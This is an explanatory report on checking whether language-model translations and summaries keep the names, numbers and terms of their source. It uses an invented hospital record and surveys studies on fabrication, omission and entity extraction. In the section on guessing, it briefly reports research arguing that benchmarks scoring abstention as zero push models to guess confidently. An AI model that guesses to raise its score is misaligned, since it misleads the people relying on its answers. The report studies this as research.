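# Checking whether language-model output preserves the names, numbers and terms of its source

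## What a preservation check compares

A preservation check compares a language model's output with its source. It extracts the names, numbers and technical terms from both texts, matches them, and reports any without a match in the other text. Such checks are useful for translations, summaries and other rewritten texts, where a fluent sentence can contain a wrong dose or a hospital that the source never mentions.

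These errors are small but can do real harm. *Critical error categories and examples*, Specia's guidelines for professional translators who annotate machine translations, includes a headline about LG that becomes one about Samsung and a meeting that moves from 8am to 8pm. Such errors can have little effect on an overall quality score. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), the translating model sometimes used native Indian digits in code and equations, where the instructions required ordinary ones. Deleting one line of the prompt cut violations from 1,012 to 607, but the average translation score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a multilingual set of multi-step reasoning questions, lists preserving names, dates and quantities as a separate requirement from preserving meaning.

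### One source and three outputs

Take an invented hospital record:

> In March 2025 Eastvale Hospital enrolled 1,250 patients. Ana Ruiz gave 840 of them 40 mg of atorvastatin and 410 a placebo; 18 withdrew.

Atorvastatin is a drug that lowers cholesterol, and a placebo is a dummy treatment. Suppose that a model rewrites the record three times:

- **Output A:** "About two-thirds of the 1,250 patients received atorvastatin."
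- **Output B:** "Northgate Hospital enrolled 1,520 patients, and Ana Ruiz gave some of them 40 mg of atorvastatin."
- **Output C:** "410 received atorvastatin and 840 a placebo."

Output A is reworded but faithful, because 840 out of 1,250 is 67.2%. Output B names the wrong hospital and transposes two digits of the enrolment figure. Every number and term in output C comes from the record, but the output swaps the two groups.

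The *source* is the text, table or record that the model received and that its output must agree with, here the hospital record. The *output* is the text that the model wrote from the source. A *reference* is a translation or summary, written by a person, that evaluators compare the output with. A preservation check does not use a reference. This matters in daily use because, as *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) points out about hospital summaries, the reference would be the document that the model has to produce.

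An *item* is a name, number or term that the check extracts and compares. A number includes its unit. Specia counts a change from 20 kilometres to 20 miles as a critical error, even though the digits stay the same. The hospital record holds ten items: March 2025, Eastvale Hospital, 1,250 patients, Ana Ruiz, 840, 40 mg, atorvastatin, 410, placebo and 18.

A *fabrication* is an item or statement in the output that the source does not support. "Northgate Hospital" and "1,520" are fabricated items. Output C contains no fabricated items, but its statements about the two groups are fabrications. An *omission* is source content that the output should have kept but did not. Output A drops seven of the ten items, or eight if "two-thirds" does not count as a form of 840. Whether any of these losses is an omission depends on what the reader needed.

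### Agreement with the source and truth about the world

A preservation check tests whether an output agrees with its source, not whether it is true. Suppose a clerk at Eastvale mistyped the enrolment as 1,250 when the real figure was 1,205. An output that gives 1,250 is faithful to the source even though the figure is wrong. One that gives 1,205 is a fabrication by the definition above, although it happens to be true. Researchers usually call agreement with the source *faithfulness* and agreement with the world *factuality*, as *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) does. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is factually correct but unfaithful to the source.

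The common word "hallucination" can mean either text that isn't grounded in the input or text that is wrong about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the word's meaning grew from the first to include the second. In this report, "fabrication" describes output only in relation to the source.

Fabrications either contradict the source (*intrinsic* hallucinations) or add something it does not support (*extrinsic* hallucinations). Ji and colleagues illustrate a contradiction with an article that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and a summary that dates it to 2021. In their example of an addition, a summary includes the claim that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article neither supports nor contradicts. In the hospital example, "1,520 patients" contradicts the record. Giving atorvastatin's brand name, Lipitor, would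 add something true that the record does not contain.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) uses logical notation to distinguish claims that a source contradicts from claims that it does not support. For a source *S* and a claim *c* in the output, *S* ⊨ *c* means that the source gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and *S* ⊨ ¬*c* means that the source contradicts it. *S* ⊭ *c* means that the source does not support the claim, which is a weaker condition than contradiction because it also covers claims the source does not address. The paper compares a test of support with a test of correctness on question answering, using short reference answers as *S*. The two tests give the same result when an answer is correct and adds nothing, when it contradicts the reference, and when it adds a false detail. But a correct answer that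 adds a true detail missing from the reference fails the test of support and passes the test of correctness.

How much this matters depends on how often additions are true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators compare one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC news articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained fabrications, most of them additions, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. The summarising systems of 2020 were far weaker than current ones, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. In one example of a correct addition, an article on a London mayoral election never gives the year, but both a model and the journalist who wrote the reference summary supplied "2016".

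Maynez and colleagues would accept true background knowledge where it makes a better summary, but they report no consensus among researchers. A preservation check can't accept a true addition such as "2016", because it compares the output only with the source, and "2016" is not there. An operator who wants to allow true additions has to look them up elsewhere. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) uses separate labels for names that the source supports, true additions, false additions and contradictions. Telling true additions from false ones requires knowledge from outside the source.

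### The four steps

1. **Extract.** The check collects the items in the source and the items in the output.
2. **Normalise.** It converts different written forms of one value or name to a single form, so that "1,250" and "1250" become the same number.
3. **Match.** It looks for a partner for each item on the other side.
4. **Decide.** It treats output items without a partner as possible fabrications and source items without a partner as possible omissions, and then passes the text, flags it or sends it to a person.

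A simple version of the procedure, looking only for fabrications, gives these results on the three outputs:

| Output | Items extracted | No partner in the source | Result | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | two-thirds; 1,250 patients; atorvastatin | two-thirds | flagged | yes |
| B | Northgate Hospital; 1,520 patients; Ana Ruiz; 40 mg; atorvastatin | Northgate Hospital; 1,520 patients | flagged | no |
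| C | 410; atorvastatin; 840; placebo | none | passes | no |

The check is designed for cases like Output B. Output C passes because the check compares only which items occur, not how the sentence connects them.

Flagging output A is a false alarm, and faithful outputs often contain numbers that the source does not. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly mentions three fugitives although the number three appears nowhere in the article. Specia's guidelines accept a translation that turns 0 Celsius into 32 Fahrenheit, which changes the number and the unit but not the temperature. A better matching step can prevent some of these false alarms. *CHI*, a scoring method for summaries by Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), treats "2,500" and "2.5K" as equal. It also accepts values within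 5% of each other and values that follow by arithmetic from numbers in the source, such as a half-year total from two quarterly figures. If the arithmetic rule also covered division, it would compare 840/1,250 = 0.672 with 0.667 and accept output A. Each of these allowances can also accept real errors, since a 5% tolerance passes a value that is wrong by 4%.

In practice, the last step often involves a human reader. For *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) translated an English test for customer-service agents into five languages. An altered value could make a task in the test impossible to complete. The team ran fixed-rule checks on 11,416 pairs of source and translation, had a model review 974 of them, and gave samples to native speakers. Reviewers approved 2,894 corrections before the final release.

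### Tasks with a source

The check suits any task in which the model must stay within a given source, such as translation, summarisation or simplification (rewriting a text in plainer language). For simplification, *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) distinguishes claims that contradict the source from claims that contradict general knowledge, much as above.

The source can also be a table. Ji and colleagues show a basketball table that gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses, and a generated match report that gives them 18 and 4. For this kind of writing, the prompt in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) forbids the model to add or omit any fact and requires it to keep all numbers and dates exactly as given. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) uses error labels that include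 "Incorrect fact", for a claim that contradicts the data, and "Not checkable", for a claim that cannot be checked against the data.

Data extraction does the reverse, turning text into a table. *LLM driven Text-to-Table Generation through Sub-Tasks Guidance and Iterative Refinement* (2025) describes models that fill a cell with a wrong value, leave it empty, or assign a value to the wrong entity. A wrong value is usually easy to catch by matching, and so is an empty cell if the source is known to contain the value. A correct value in the wrong row is the same kind of error as the one in output C.

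When a model answers from memory, a preservation check has no source text to compare the answer with. Bang and colleagues describe a user who asks about a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and a model that praises its collection of novels. A check could extract "Storyhouse" and "Hong Kong" from the answer but would have no names from a source to compare them with. The evidence for or against such an answer could be anywhere in the training data, or outside it, so finding it is a search problem. If a system first retrieves documents and instructs the model to answer from them, those documents become the source and the check applies again.

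### Why a summary may drop what a translation must keep

A translation should carry over everything in its source except where the client has ordered a change. For example, a translation of the Eastvale record that omits "18 withdrew" is wrong, whoever reads it. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a collection of test sentences from manuals for farm machinery, takes its name from the "invariants" of a translation, the content that must not change. These include numbers, units, negations and conditions such as "after cleaning". The MQM Community Group's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Issue Types* (2018), a catalogue of translation errors, defines accuracy as reflecting the source while "allowing for any differences authorized by specifications", so a manual may convert millimetres to inches if the client requests it.

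Lin and colleagues compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes on 5,000 hospital admissions with the summaries that clinicians had written of the same admissions. They found that 63.5% of the sentences had no bearing on the summary and only 5.9% appeared in it directly. These percentages are rough, because a language model assigned the labels and agreed only moderately with two clinicians who labelled a sample. Still, summaries are meant to leave things out, and a check that reported every dropped item would clearly give its user too many alerts. Lin and colleagues therefore ask whether a sentence is *salient*, meaning that it belongs in the summary, and whether the summary *covers* it. An omission is a salient sentence that the summary does not cover.

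What belongs in a summary also depends on its length. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ten-word summaries written by models tend to convey what a study is about, while the study's design and the statistical significance of its results appear mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. A measure that ignores length can give misleading scores. The model in *Focus On Facts* (2026) scores how similar two texts are, and its training rewards keeping nearly all the facts. On 1,600 news summaries, that training reduced the correlation between the model's source-summary similarity scores and experts' consistency ratings from 0.21 to 0.02, probably because the score penalised faithful summaries for being short.

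Medical evidence suggests that summaries should be checked for omissions as well as fabrications. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave written feedback on 147 AI summaries of patient charts. Lin and colleagues counted 46 omissions and 5 fabrications in that feedback. This is a small group judging one tool, but the gap is wide. Omissions are also harder to see. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a missing fact leaves no words in the output to inspect, and that a summary can be fully supported by the source and still lack a decisive qualification. A check on summaries therefore requires a list, made in advance, of the items that matter. For the Eastvale record, a safety officer would list the 18 withdrawals, but the editor of a one-line news item probably would not.

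## Why fluent output invents or drops names and numbers

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability at each step. Many names could fill the gap in "___ Hospital enrolled 1,250 patients". "Northgate" fits as well as "Eastvale", and only the source determines which name is right. The source is part of the model's input and makes the names it contains much more probable, which is usually enough for the model to write the right one. Fabrications appear when the source has too little influence or something else outweighs it. Even a model fine-tuned to translate an output back into the source's language can replace the words it received with the usual wording.

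### Guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model will produce plausible errors even if its training texts contain none. During *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible but false ones. Any model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. If this classifier is wrong at a rate *c* on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, then the model's own rate of writing errors is at least

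2*c* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is small after pretraining. Birthdays show what this means. Nothing about a person's name reveals the date, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so *c* is large and |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

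Later training could teach a model to admit that it does not know, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that developers who optimise for such tests get models that guess.

The birthday argument concerns facts that a model must recall. In a translation or summary, the right name is in the input, so the 20% figure does not apply. The argument matters more when the output requires a detail that the source lacks. For example, the Eastvale record never gives the length of the trial, so a summary form with a field for it could lead a model to invent a plausible number of weeks.

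Researchers have found signals inside language models that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. When they changed these signals, a chat model invented facts about unknown people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Some inventions may therefore start with a false signal of familiarity, although this work concerned questions answered from memory rather than from a source text.

### Copying from the source

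*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced how Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 36 layers, copies names from its input to its output. The researchers put 100 names into short prompts such as "My friend is Einstein" and asked the model to repeat the name. Two groups of layers in the second half of the model did almost all the copying.

The team then stopped the other words in the prompt from drawing on the name, but the position where the model writes its answer could still do so directly. Almost half the time, the model gave a different form of the right name, such as "George" for "Orwell". With two of the five prompts it often gave a wrong name or none, and in one case it answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel". The model seems to use different computations to copy the exact word and to recover which person it refers to, and it can recover the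 person even when it fails to copy the word. Models normally copy such short names correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how common these errors are.

Models can miscopy long and repetitive inputs even without interference. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made of two symbols and to turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. All three failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones.

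Wen and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can copy its input. It can copy by position, finding the tenth item of the input when it has to write the tenth item of the output, or by context, finding the last few tokens it wrote in the input and copying whatever comes next. Copying by context goes wrong when the same sequence occurs in several places. To test this, the team built 1,000-token strings by repeating a short block and then changing some tokens at random. The more repetitions survived intact, the less accurate the copies were. Small models the team trained for the study used a mixture of both methods.

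Ordinary documents are much less repetitive than these strings, but tables and financial reports repeat the same phrases next to different figures. If ten rows of a table contain "40 mg of atorvastatin", a model that matches by context could continue from the wrong row. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test based on company filings, describes a similar-looking error in which a model found the right percentages, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years. The example doesn't show what caused the swap.

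### Knowledge from training

Models can also replace details in the source with familiar facts from their training. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two studies. In one from 2021, models kept to their trained answer about 47% of the time. In the other, from 2024, they followed a passage that contradicted their trained answer about 96% of the time. The 2021 study only swapped names in existing passages, which left other details that pointed to the original name.

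Jeripity Venkata then tested newer models on 450 facts, such as who directed a film, by showing them a sentence with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had first answered from memory, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second setting, the models were less likely to follow the sentence if the subject was famous. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the subject's Wikipedia page views cut the odds by 31% to 40%. Most translation and summarisation resembles the first setting, where the models rarely overrode the text they were given. A long conversation in which the model has already discussed the subject is closer to the second.

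In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, and asked nine models the same questions about both versions. All nine did worse at reasoning about the invented versions, with drops of up to 15.7% on one kind of question. Some did worse even when they only had to find an answer stated in the text; GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell by 7.0%. But when the models were wrong, they rarely gave the real-world facts instead. Unfamiliar names seem to make a text harder to process, so a model may make errors on a source full of obscure names even when it has no competing knowledge of them.

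### Digits and tokens

Grammar and meaning narrow down the next word of a sentence, but they barely limit the next digit of a measurement. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares copying a list of decimals to copying random bits, because a wrong digit doesn't make the neighbouring digits look wrong. Copying long numbers is also harder because models often split them into several tokens of uneven length and must produce all of them in the right order.

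In *As Easy as 1, 2, 3*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) suspected that this splitting was one cause of the errors they found in machine translation. Given 1000009 infected people, one English-Chinese system wrote 100009 and another wrote 10009. Numbers with repeated digits were especially likely to lose or gain a digit. The rest of the sentence still reads naturally after such an error, since "patients" can follow 1,520 as easily as 1,250.

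Small error rates add up in a long text. If a model copies each number correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it copies all *N* numbers correctly with probability *q*^*N*. The chance of getting all 300 numbers right in a text is 74% when *q* is 99.9%, and 5% when *q* is 99%.

A model that writes the wrong number may still hold the right one internally. *Before the Word* (2026) cites work in which simple classifiers, applied to a model's internal states, recovered the size of a number more reliably than the model's answers did. Some errors may therefore arise when the model puts a value into words, after it has processed the source correctly.

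### Learning from unsupported examples

Developers often *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. If the example summaries contain names that their sources lack, the model learns to add such names. The journalist who added "2016" in Maynez and colleagues' example wrote a sensible summary, but a model trained on thousands of similar pairs of sources and summaries learns that a summary may include a year its source doesn't mention. These additions also cause problems for metrics that use the example summaries as references.

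It is hard to tell how much unsupported details in training examples contribute to errors in current models. The nearest recent evidence is *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), which compares a model before and after fine-tuning on financial text. Fine-tuning raised the rate of overt number fabrication, such as invented sums of money, from 5.4% to 82.5% in one version and 90.8% in another. The comparison does not show whether unsupported details in the training examples caused the increase.

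### Names across languages

When two languages use different scripts or different forms of a name, a model has to connect the name with its counterpart in the other language rather than just copy it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*. They asked 12 models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, to translate the names in 2,619 facts between 17 languages. They also asked the models about the facts themselves in each language, for example where France's capital is.

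For each of the 136 pairs of languages, the team compared how well a model translated the names with how consistently it recalled the facts. The correlation was above 0.7 for the subjects of the facts, such as France, and above 0.5 for the objects, such as Paris. A model rarely recalled facts consistently in two languages if it could not translate the names between them. Adding the subject's English name to the prompt improved recall substantially, which suggests that weak links between names in different languages helped cause the failures.

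Liu and colleagues did not compare rare names with common ones, so their results do not show whether models have weaker links between a rare name's forms in different languages. This seems likely, because models have seen fewer texts that connect those forms. The study also gives no error rate for names in running text, where the surrounding sentences offer more clues.

### Why content goes missing

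The details a model keeps in a summary may not be the ones the reader needs. Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, studied summaries of sections from 1,000 annual company reports, each section about 17,000 words long. Of the summary sentences that GPT-4 copied nearly word for word, more than 60% came from the first fifth of the report and less than 10% from the middle.

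The beginning of a report may simply contain the most important material. To test this, Cao and colleagues shuffled the paragraphs. Claude 2 drew evenly on all parts of the shuffled text, and the sentences it used still tended to come from the beginning of the original. GPT-4 still favoured whatever came first. So for GPT-4, a fact's position affected its chance of reaching the summary, regardless of its importance.

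Both models also rarely used numbers that appeared only in tables. Such numbers made up more than half of the numbers in the reports, but only 8.37% of those in Claude 2.1's summaries and 4.98% of those in GPT-4's. The older GPT-3.5, which could take in only about 5,000 words of each report, used no numbers in 831 of its 1,000 summaries. These models are several generations old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

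Models omit numbers even when the instructions forbid it. Haque and colleagues asked eleven open models to copy lists of decimals into Python code. The copy was complete in 41% of the runs with 100 numbers, but in none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500. GPT-OSS-120B copied every list of 100 perfectly, but its median run on lists of 500 contained 205 of the numbers, and its best contained 271. The best runs of the two strongest models ended at about the same point, which suggests a limit on output length or a tendency to stop early, though Haque and colleagues could not tell which. In more than half of the runs with 500 numbers, the code did not contain a single number in its exact form.

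A language model may drop names and numbers from a long list because it has no explicit counter to record which items it has already written, so it can lose its place among similar ones. Training may also contribute, because developers reward models for concise answers, which can favour shortening a long list over copying it. Repetition makes it harder for a model to keep its place. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports three attempts by Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 300 identical characters. One copy was too long, another was too short, and the third was empty.

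### How often numbers go wrong

Wang and colleagues ran an early systematic test of number translation in 2021, before large language models were widely used for translation. They inserted numbers into template sentences and ran them through two commercial systems and a set of research models, in both directions between English and four other languages. A system passed an example if it translated the number perfectly. Numbers written out as words were the hardest, with an average pass rate of 70.8%. Pass rates varied even more by language, from 99.6% for English to Tamil down to 40.8% for English to Nepali. These rates are probably lower than in everyday use, because the team chose number formats to expose weaknesses.

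Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, tested how nine models translated numbers in Chinese and English sentences from real business data. They sorted the numbers into ten types, including ranges, fractions, ordinals and strings such as staff numbers, and listed the acceptable translations of each. The models translated about 99% of decimals correctly. For large units such as "million" and "billion", which Chinese groups differently, average accuracy was 81.9% into Chinese and 78.0% into English.

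Tang and colleagues report an error rate of up to 20% for Llama 3.1 8B on large units. Their detailed results show 25.7% when translating into Chinese and 12.7% into English, an average of 19.2%. The larger Llama 3.1 70B made fewer of these errors into Chinese (9.6%) but more into English (17.3%), so size alone did not solve the problem. GLM-4-9B-Chat did best overall, with average scores of 97.2% and 96.2% across the ten types.

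For summaries, Cao and colleagues checked the numbers in a sample of 20 reports for each model by hand. They judged 6.48% of the numbers wrong for Claude 2.0, 3.97% for Claude 2.1 and 5.74% for GPT-4, and sorted the errors into four types:

| Type of error | What happens | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | The report contains no basis for the number | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
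| Arithmetic error | The model calculates wrongly from numbers in the report | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Rounding error | The model rounds a number wrongly | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Context mismatch | A number from the report describes the wrong thing | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |

The four rates for Claude 2.0 and GPT-4 add up to less than Cao and colleagues' totals, and one person did all the annotation, so small differences between the models mean little. But context mismatch was the most common type of error for all three models. In this type of error, a profit of 75 million might become a debt of 75 million, as in output C of the Eastvale example. Many numbers that did not appear in the reports were legitimate. For Claude 2.0, 86.36% of them came from simple operations such as rounding or subtraction.

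There appear to be no published rates for how often the leading models of 2026 change numbers when they translate or summarise ordinary text. The newest results on translation come from *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026), which tested five small open models on dates, times and numbers in English and German. The best model scored 78.9% with a plain instruction to translate. Kaye gave one point for the right value and another for the right local format, so lost points can reflect wrong formats as well as wrong values. The models did get some values wrong, turning "14 Uhr" (2 pm) into "2:30 pm" and dropping the day from some dates.

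Other recent studies measure different things. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 0.08% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.0% for Mistral 3, but it counts every kind of fabricated information in answers to questions. In *CIFQA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16.34% of calculation-heavy financial questions wrong and GPT-5.3 got 54.95%, but these are errors in arithmetic more than in copying. Current leading models probably make fewer errors on ordinary text than the small models that Tang and colleagues tested, but nobody seems to have measured how many fewer.

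### Why the errors are hard to notice

Tang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B translate a Chinese sentence about a company with revenue of more than $100 billion, a profit of $50 million, assets of $350 billion and cash reserves of $13.4 billion. In the English translation, the revenue was more than $10 billion, the profit $50 million, the assets $35 billion and the cash reserves $3.4 billion. Three of the four figures are wrong, but the sentence reads well and describes a plausible company, so someone who sees only the English has no reason to doubt it.

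A few errors, however, can be noticed without the source. Another model in the same study turned "five out of six unsafe signals" into six out of five, which is impossible. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a Danish translation of a law question in which a 200-acre plot first stays at 200 acres and later becomes 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area. A careful reader could spot the inconsistency, but if the translator had written hectares both times, the reader would have needed the English original to find the mistake.

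Fluency scores have the same limitation as readers, because they measure how natural a text is, and a wrong figure is as natural as the right one. BLEU and COMET, two common translation scores, compare the output with a reference, so a wrong figure can lower them. But Tang and colleagues point out that a wrong number is often a single wrong token, which lowers such a score only slightly.

A model's internal signals can help detect some fabrications. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that these signals mainly show whether the model is recalling something it has stored, not whether its output is true. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in training data, so the model produces a false statement linking them in much the same way as a true one. Fabrications without such an association produce different internal signals and are easier to detect. Errors built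 on familiar pairings are therefore the hardest to detect this way, and readers are also likely to believe them.

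## Extracting the names, numbers and terms

A preservation check can compare only the items it extracts. It misses a fabricated name if it fails to extract that name from the output, and it may wrongly flag a faithful output if it fails to extract a real name from the source. Digits, names and technical terms are recognisable in different ways, so a check usually needs more than one extraction method.

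### Patterns for numbers, dates and codes

A *regular expression* is a pattern that describes a sequence of characters. This one finds numbers, together with a unit if one of three follows:

```
\d+(?:[.,]\d+)*(?:\s?(?:mg|ml|%))?
```

The first part of the pattern matches a run of digits, the second extends the match across commas and decimal points, and the third adds any unit. In the Eastvale record, the pattern finds 2025, 1,250, 840, 40 mg, 410 and 18. It leaves out "March" from "March 2025" and "patients" from "1,250 patients", and it misses Eastvale Hospital, Ana Ruiz, atorvastatin and placebo. In output A, it finds 1,250 but not "two-thirds", because number words need a separate step to convert them to values.

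Patterns are fast and predictable, and a developer can see why one failed. But they match characters without regard to meaning, so this pattern splits the French form "1 250" into 1 and 250, and extracts 19 from "COVID-19". Katwe and colleagues note that a word such as "doubled" expresses a quantity without a number to extract.

Patterns can also find items that other methods miss. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe (2026) labelled names and dates in Luxembourgish text using Wikipedia links and a language model. They added patterns for dates because both methods missed some.

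### Recognisers and glossaries

A *named-entity recogniser* is a model trained on sentences in which people have marked the names. It labels each word as the start of a name, the continuation of one, or neither, and gives each name a type, such as person, place or organisation. It uses the surrounding words, so it can find "Eastvale Hospital" even if the hospital isn't on a list. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, proposed metrics for names that appear in a summary but not in its source.

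Researchers usually score extractors by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of extracted items that are right) and recall *R* (the share of the text's items that the extractor finds):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

A perfect extractor scores 1. Here precision and recall compare an extractor's results with human labels on a single text, unlike source precision and source recall, which compare an output with its source.

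*NameTag 3* (Straková and Straka, 2025) describes a free recogniser with 355 million parameters that scores 0.94 on English news. It processed the 3,684 test sentences in 4.6 seconds. On the same hardware, DeepSeek-R1, a general language model with 70 billion parameters, took 25 hours and scored 0.74, even with five worked examples in its prompt. A recogniser of this kind can't invent a name, because it only labels words already in the text.

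For technical terms, a check can look up each entry of a glossary in both texts. With a glossary of two entries, "atorvastatin" and "placebo", it would find both terms in the Eastvale record. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2025) argues that recognising genes and chemicals depends less on context than on having met the particular name before, which is a reason to use lists for this vocabulary. But a glossary covers only known terms. If an output replaced atorvastatin with a drug missing from the glossary, the check would report atorvastatin as a possible omission but miss the new drug.

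Katwe and colleagues combine patterns with a recogniser to extract quantities, then attach each number to the nearest name or noun phrase. This distinguishes an acquisition price of $4.2 billion from annual revenue of $4.2 billion.

### Asking a language model for a list

A language model can be prompted to extract any type of item, such as every dose and its drug, without the labelled sentences needed to train a recogniser. The results depend heavily on the prompt. *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026) tested how well models extract seven kinds of legal reference from court judgments and UN resolutions. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.723 to 0.871. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.873, slightly above the 0.849 scored by a recogniser trained on about 2,100 labelled sentences. A set of regular expressions scored 0.345.

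Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *Universal NER v2*, found much weaker results when they gave three smaller or older models the guidelines written for human annotators, without tuning the prompt. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 0.497, compared with 0.741 between human annotators. GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262 names in a set of English sentences where people had marked 682, apparently including general references to organisations. In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30% to 60% fewer names than people did.

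Some of these errors would not matter to a preservation check. For example, the models often ignored a rule to label countries and similar entities as organisations rather than places. A check needs to extract "France" but often doesn't need its type. How the legal dataset was built gives a better idea of how often a model misses an item completely. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the sentences first, and a person then corrected its labels. Of the 8,094 references in the final version, the person had changed the label or boundaries of 519 and added 325, or 4%, that the model had missed. The true share may be higher, because someone who starts from a model's labels can overlook the same references the model did.

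Prompted models also tend to return items without reliable positions in the text, as *PrionNER* (2026) notes for medical papers. A check should therefore look for each item in the text it supposedly came from and discard any that isn't there. Some systems skip extraction by having the model that writes the output list its own items, which makes the check depend on the model it is checking.

### Choosing which items to extract

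The choice of item types can start from the harm that an error could do:

| Item type | Example | Possible harm | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 40 mg | A patient takes the wrong amount | Pattern with units |
| Amount of money | $4.2 billion | An investor misjudges a deal | Pattern with currencies |
| Party | Ana Ruiz | A report blames the wrong person | Recogniser |
| Identifier | resolution 1373 (2001) | A lawyer relies on the wrong document | Pattern for each format |
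| Technical term | atorvastatin | A pharmacist supplies the wrong drug | Glossary |

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) reports that errors in summaries most often involved names, numbers and pronouns. In the summaries that Katwe and colleagues analysed, quantities accounted for 39.2% of the errors in financial texts but less than 20% in news, medical and legal ones. These shares are rough, because the collection included summaries with planted errors, but they suggest that anyone checking financial reports should put most of their effort into numbers.

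Small numbers need their own rules. "One" is a quantity in "one tablet" but not in "one might expect", so a check can extract the word only when a unit or relevant noun follows it. Ignoring every number below ten would be simpler, but it would miss a change from two tablets to three.

List numbering causes a similar problem. If a model turns a paragraph into five numbered points, a simple pattern extracts the numbers 1 to 5, and the check may report them all as fabrications. The check can avoid this by removing any number at the start of a line that is followed by a full stop or bracket. In legal texts, however, some of these numbers are meaningful. Skura and colleagues removed page numbers from their texts but kept paragraph numbers, which form part of a legal reference.

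### Accuracy by language

Recognisers work best in languages with plenty of labelled text. In *Generative vs. Encoder Models for Multilingual NER*, Mahesh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained several models on up to 5,000 sentences per Indian language. The table gives their best recogniser for three languages, along with results for NameTag 3.

| Language | Test texts and types of name | F1 | Study |
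|---|---|---|---|
| English | News, 4 types | 0.941 | Straková and Straka |
| English | OntoNotes, 18 types | 0.902 | Straková and Straka |
| German | News, 4 types | 0.878 | Straková and Straka |
| Chinese | Universal NER, 3 types | 0.915 | Straková and Straka |
| Chinese | OntoNotes, 18 types | 0.818 | Straková and Straka |
| Arabic | OntoNotes, 18 types | 0.755 | Straková and Straka |
| Marathi | News, 3 types | 0.755 | Mahesh and colleagues |
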